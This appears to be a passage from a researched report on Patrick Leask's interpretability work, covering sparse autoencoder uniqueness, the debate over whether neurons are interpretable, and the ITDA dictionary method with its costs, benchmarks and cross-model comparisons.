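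Leask and colleagues applied their stitching rule, which matches a latent if its decoder similarity with any latent in the other SAE is above 0.7, so several latents could share the same match. EleutherAI paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, then required a similarity above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder weights. If one SAE has three near-copies of a latent that the other has only once, the first rule gives three matches and the second gives at most one.

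The SAEs also differed. EleutherAI used TopK SAEs and noted earlier evidence that SAEs trained with the basic penalty, like Leask's, are more stable. Nobody has applied both rules to the same SAEs, so it isn't clear how much of the gap each difference explains.

Even so, the EleutherAI results are a serious problem for uniqueness. Adding a third SAE only reduced the share of latents without a counterpart from 47% to 35%, and many of the unmatched latents were interpretable, so they weren't just noise. Wider SAEs also agreed less with each other, though one would expect them to agree more if larger SAEs were converging on a true list of features. The same group later reported an overlap of only about 30% for a much larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

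### Attempts at more atomic latents

If the sparsity penalty produces compounds, a different training objective might avoid them. Bussmann and Nanda tried this in 2025 with Noa Nabeshima and Adam Karvonen. In their Matryoshka SAEs, each nested dictionary must rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it:

L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen dictionary sizes. In the earlier example, an inner dictionary of six latents would have to reconstruct every coloured shape by itself, so it would need to keep colours and shapes separate. Matryoshka SAEs showed less absorption than ordinary ones but had somewhat higher reconstruction error. Latents in the outer dictionaries can still be compounds, and a researcher still has to choose the sizes.

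A more direct approach uses the meta-SAE as an opponent. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together, and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its decoder directions. The penalty for latent i is

p_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖² / σ²)

where d̂_i is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty fades as the reconstruction gets worse. On GPT-2 Large, the average correlation between the activity of different latents fell by 7.5%. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents rose by 7.6%, while the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

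These gains are small. The average description score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. In Levinson's main example, a latent for the word "too" splits into one for "too hot" and another for "me too", and both scored lower than the original. Splitting a latent by word sense is also closer to ordinary feature splitting than to separating Einstein into science and Germany.

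Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, objected that Leask and colleagues, among others, had proposed properties such as atomicity and completeness without first saying what the latents are for. They proposed that latents should be units to which a person can attribute a model's behaviour. On this view, a unit is atomic if the explanation doesn't divide it further, so an Einstein latent could qualify even though its direction has structure. From this purpose they derived five requirements: no duplicates, full coverage, one concept per latent, no unused latents, and few active latents per input.

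This definition is easier to satisfy, but many SAEs still don't meet it. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In 17 of 18 combinations of size and design on GPT-2 Small, sparser SAEs also concentrated more of their activation in a few latents. Zhang and Wang suggested that stronger sparsity may not produce finer units, which is another reason to doubt that the sparsity penalty produces atomic ones.

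### Nanda's pragmatism and the return to neurons

Nanda's interests moved away from finding the right units. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation from March 2025, Nanda (2025) discussed the waning enthusiasm for SAEs and a shift in interpretability from perfect understanding to solving practical problems. That month his team at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and made SAE research a lower priority. The ICLR paper, presented in April, fits this change well, because if there is no correct dictionary to find, it is natural to judge dictionaries by how useful they are for a particular task.

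In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revived the search for natural units by arguing that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. He now thinks that he and others misread it, and that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts was responding to a V shape common to both. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, though he warned that the figure depends on what counts as one thing.

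Nanda thought the claim stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's account. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was harsher, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

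More detailed evidence followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model and found that most neurons have a single role or one that greatly outweighs the others, and that a short description of a neuron was enough to distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. The first author, Curt Tigges, also co-authored the ICLR paper. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

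None of this contradicts the ICLR paper, which recommended looking for alternatives to SAEs. Neurons also avoid the main weakness of SAEs, because they come with the model and don't depend on a random seed or a chosen dictionary size. But this doesn't make them atomic. By Cammarata's own account, a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has a separate neuron for each, which is much like feature splitting.

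It also does not make explanations short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

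## From May 2025: a cheaper method and a change of field

The ICLR paper advised researchers to try SAEs of several sizes, but training even one can be expensive. Training requires activations from hundreds of millions of tokens, and an SAE can have more parameters than the language model it is applied to. The largest public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model. Many academics therefore use SAEs that others have released, and can study only the models those SAEs were trained on.

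SAEs are also hard to compare between models. Two models can behave identically even when one's activations are a rotated version of the other's, so a decoder direction from one has no meaning in the other. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed addressed both problems with Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from stored activations instead of training one. They released the work as a preprint in May 2025 and presented it at ICML that July.

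### How ITDA works

Each entry in an ITDA dictionary is the model's activation on one token of one text, scaled to length one. Instead of an encoder, ITDA uses matching pursuit, a 1993 algorithm that decomposes a new activation by picking dictionary entries one at a time. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already tried replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a search of this kind, but kept the trained dictionary.

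Matching pursuit keeps track of the residual r, the part of the activation it has not yet explained, which at the start is the whole activation x. Each step has three parts:

1. Find the entry d_j for which r · d_j is largest in absolute value.
2. Add c = r · d_j to that entry's coefficient.
3. Replace r with r − c d_j.

The number of steps, fixed in advance, sets the sparsity. Suppose the dictionary has two directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (3, 1), and the algorithm takes two steps. The activation scores 3 with the first direction and 2.6 with the second, so the algorithm picks the first with a coefficient of 3. This leaves a residual of (0, 1), which scores 0 with the first direction and 0.8 with the second, so the algorithm adds 0.8 of the second direction. The reconstruction is now (3.48, 0.64), and the residual is (−0.48, 0.36), with a squared length of 0.36.

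Taking the steps one at a time matters because the directions overlap. Using both initial scores, 3 and 2.6, at once would give (4.56, 2.08), far past the target.

The same calculation decides whether the dictionary grows. ITDA starts with a few common activations, then works through the training text and applies one rule:

add x / ‖x‖ to the dictionary if ‖x − x̂‖² > τ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. With a threshold of 0.2, ITDA adds the activation in the example to the dictionary, since its error is 0.36. ITDA stores it as roughly (0.95, 0.32) and can then rebuild it exactly in one step. With a threshold of 0.5, ITDA doesn't add it. The paper is inconsistent about which version of matching pursuit it uses. Its pseudocode for training names orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the coefficients after each step and would leave no error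 in this example, but the main text and the full algorithm in the appendix describe the plain version.

The ICLR paper's objection that the researcher chooses the dictionary size also applies to ITDA, because a lower threshold gives a larger dictionary. The dictionary also depends on the order of the training text. If the activation (3, 1) joins first, a later activation of (3, 1.1) is left out because it is already easy to rebuild, but if the order is reversed, (3, 1.1) joins instead. Leask and colleagues thought the order could be very important for language models and left the question for later work.

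### Cost and quality

Leask and colleagues say ITDA needs about 1% of the data and 1% of the training time of an SAE. The data figure is fair, since their main comparisons used 1.2 million tokens for ITDA and hundreds of millions for the SAEs. The time figure looks too low. On GPT-2 Small, an ITDA dictionary took 8 minutes on average and an SAE took two to eight hours, depending on its size, so ITDA needed about 2% to 7% of the time. Once built, ITDA also takes more computation to use, because matching pursuit searches the whole dictionary again at every step, whereas an SAE's encoder processes each activation in a single pass.

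Leask and his co-authors assessed quality by measuring how well a model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations. On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs, the original type with the basic sparsity penalty, but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B it did much worse than the available SAEs. They suggested making up the difference with larger dictionaries, since these take little compute to build, but acknowledged that dictionary size also affects how interpretable the latents are.

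The evidence on interpretability is less clear. In the paper's introduction, Leask and colleagues describe ITDA's automated interpretability scores as comparable to those of SAEs, but in the discussion they acknowledge that ITDA does worse than recent SAE types such as TopK on interpretability tasks. They urged strong caution about all these scores. The benchmark was designed for SAEs, and they left out two of its tests because those tests rely on assumptions about the decoder that do not hold for ITDA. Unlike SAE latents, ITDA latents can have negative activations, which complicates any test that ranks latents by how active they are.

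#### Dictionaries for Llama

The method needed so little computation that Leask and his co-authors could build dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card, using a million activations for each model. The card didn't have to run the models, because the team had collected the activations separately with tools that give researchers access to the internals of large models.

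They presented this as a large step beyond existing open SAEs, which they said stopped at models of 27 billion parameters. That figure was out of date when the preprint appeared, because Goodfire had announced open SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025. Even so, the 405B dictionary was for a model almost six times as large.

Collecting enough activations to run the standard benchmark on these models was too expensive, so the only evidence of the dictionaries' quality is a set of examples from the 70B model. That model's dictionary has 17,939 latents. The paper discusses three of them, which its authors say they cherry-picked. One responds to the word "How", another to expressions of surprise, and the third to offers of help, especially with homework.

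Every ITDA latent comes with a label, the text and token that produced it, whereas an SAE latent has no meaning attached until someone studies it. The label can be useful, as with the surprise latent, which comes from the word "surprising" and is activated most strongly by text about being astounded by how goats climb. But the homework latent comes from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, and you can't tell from the label alone whether the word or its context matters.

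The paper also decomposes whole activations, and these examples are harder to interpret. One is for the word "information" in a patent for a camera system. The strongest entry comes from a text about electronic imaging and the second from another patent, which both make sense. The fifth comes from someone trying to gather "as much information" as possible about labour pains, presumably because of the shared word. Lower entries include fragments about walking speed in old age and dental surgery. Most of the weaker entries in the list of more than 20 have no obvious connection to cameras. Leask and his co-authors acknowledged that small activations are difficult to interpret, as they are in SAEs.

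### Comparing models

ITDA's labels let researchers compare models without aligning their activations. They can run any two models on the same text and check whether the same token from the same passage entered both dictionaries. The idea builds on the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues (2022), which describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of example inputs. Those examples were random, whereas ITDA selects examples whose activations its existing dictionary rebuilds badly.

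Leask and colleagues measured the overlap between two dictionaries with the Jaccard index, the number of entries in both divided by the number in either:

S(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two dictionaries have four entries each and share three, there are five different entries in total and the index is 3/5 = 0.6.

They tested this on five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random starting point. A given layer should do much the same job in every copy, so under a good measure, layer 3 of one copy should be most similar to layer 3 of another. The scores below are the proportion of layers that each measure matched correctly. SVCCA and CKA are established measures that compare the activations themselves.

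| Measure | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA with the Jaccard index | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ITDA is clearly ahead of CKA on both models. On GPT-2 Small, it leads relative representations by only 0.01, or about three of the few hundred layer comparisons possible with five copies, and the paper gives no margin of error. Its lead over them on GPT-2 Medium is much more convincing.

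Two smaller experiments gave sensible results. When Leask and his co-authors combined the dictionaries from all of a model's layers, they found more overlap between copies of the same size (0.56 to 0.59) than between a Small and a Medium model (0.46 to 0.47). They also built dictionaries at regular points during the training of three Pythia models. The dictionaries for the first two layers stopped changing in the last third of training, while those for later layers kept changing, which matches earlier findings that early layers settle first.

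They were most interested in using the method for model diffing, or finding what has changed between two versions of a model. For example, if fine-tuning made a model more sycophantic, a change in its dictionary might reveal it, but they did not test this. An overlap of 0.57 between two dictionaries shows that the models differ, but not whether the difference is worrying.

They recommended ITDA for very large models and for studies that need many dictionaries, such as one for every stage of a model's training. They did not recommend it as a general replacement for SAEs where public SAEs exist, including for tracing how a model carries out a task.

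### Later tests and cheaper SAEs

Few other researchers appear to have used ITDA. The most direct outside test came almost immediately, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025). It applied ITDA and TopK SAEs to FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, and found that ITDA generally gave better reconstructions at similar dictionary sizes. ITDA had done less well against TopK on language models.

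They also had a language model describe each latent from images that activated it, then judge whether other images fitted the description. ITDA and the SAEs scored about the same, but when the researchers looked at the latents themselves, ITDA's mostly tracked general properties such as colours and textures, while the SAEs' tracked objects such as hats and faces. Shabalin and colleagues warned that their scoring might reward simple properties such as colour, which would have favoured ITDA. They tried several changes to ITDA, including storing the unexplained residual instead of the whole activation, but none significantly improved the trade-off between dictionary size and accuracy.

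ITDA probably did badly on Gemma because it uses stored activations as its dictionary, not because it uses matching pursuit. MP-SAE, introduced in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), also uses matching pursuit as the encoder but learns its dictionary through training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that MP-SAEs have lower reconstruction error on Gemma 2 2B than the ordinary SAEs they were compared with, so matching pursuit can work well on that model. However, MP-SAEs take much longer to train than ordinary SAEs. They also did worse at picking out specified concepts, so better reconstruction did not make them more useful for interpretation.

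Meanwhile, companies have found ways to train SAEs on very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and training an SAE on them. Ten machines with eight graphics processors each can collect that many in about six hours. Training SAEs at this scale is therefore possible, but not for most university groups. At the speed Goodfire reports, one of those machines could collect a million activations, as many as ITDA used for each Llama model, in a little over a minute. ITDA's lower computing needs still matter to researchers with little computing power, if they can accept the loss of quality.

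### The interpretability benchmark

The doubts about scoring ITDA reflect a wider lack of reliable measures of how interpretable a model or method is. Leask's subproject at AI Forensics was an attempt to create a benchmark for models by training other models to interpret them. It was motivated by the limits of earlier work, in which researchers had studied networks largely by hand, with great effort, and had worked out the algorithms behind particular subtasks but not whole networks. AI Forensics hoped developers could use the benchmark when designing a model to make sure its internal workings could be explained.

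Automating the work would have made the measurement much cheaper, but a trained interpreter might succeed by using patterns that no person could follow. A high score therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that people could understand the model.

### The Astra fellowship

By April 2026, Leask was an Astra fellow at Constellation, and his mentor was Charlie Griffin of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's technical safety research is about preventing the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, fellows do full-time research and receive a stipend of $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing if their work is empirical. The programme has workspace at Constellation's research centre in Berkeley.

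Leask's topic as a fellow is not public, so this report infers the change of field from his choice of mentor. As of July 2026, ML Anthology's index of his papers, *Leask, Patrick*, listed nothing after ITDA. It also omits his 2023 preprint on CoinRun, so it may have missed a newer preprint. The most recent source on him, his Durham profile from August 2026, does not mention the fellowship.
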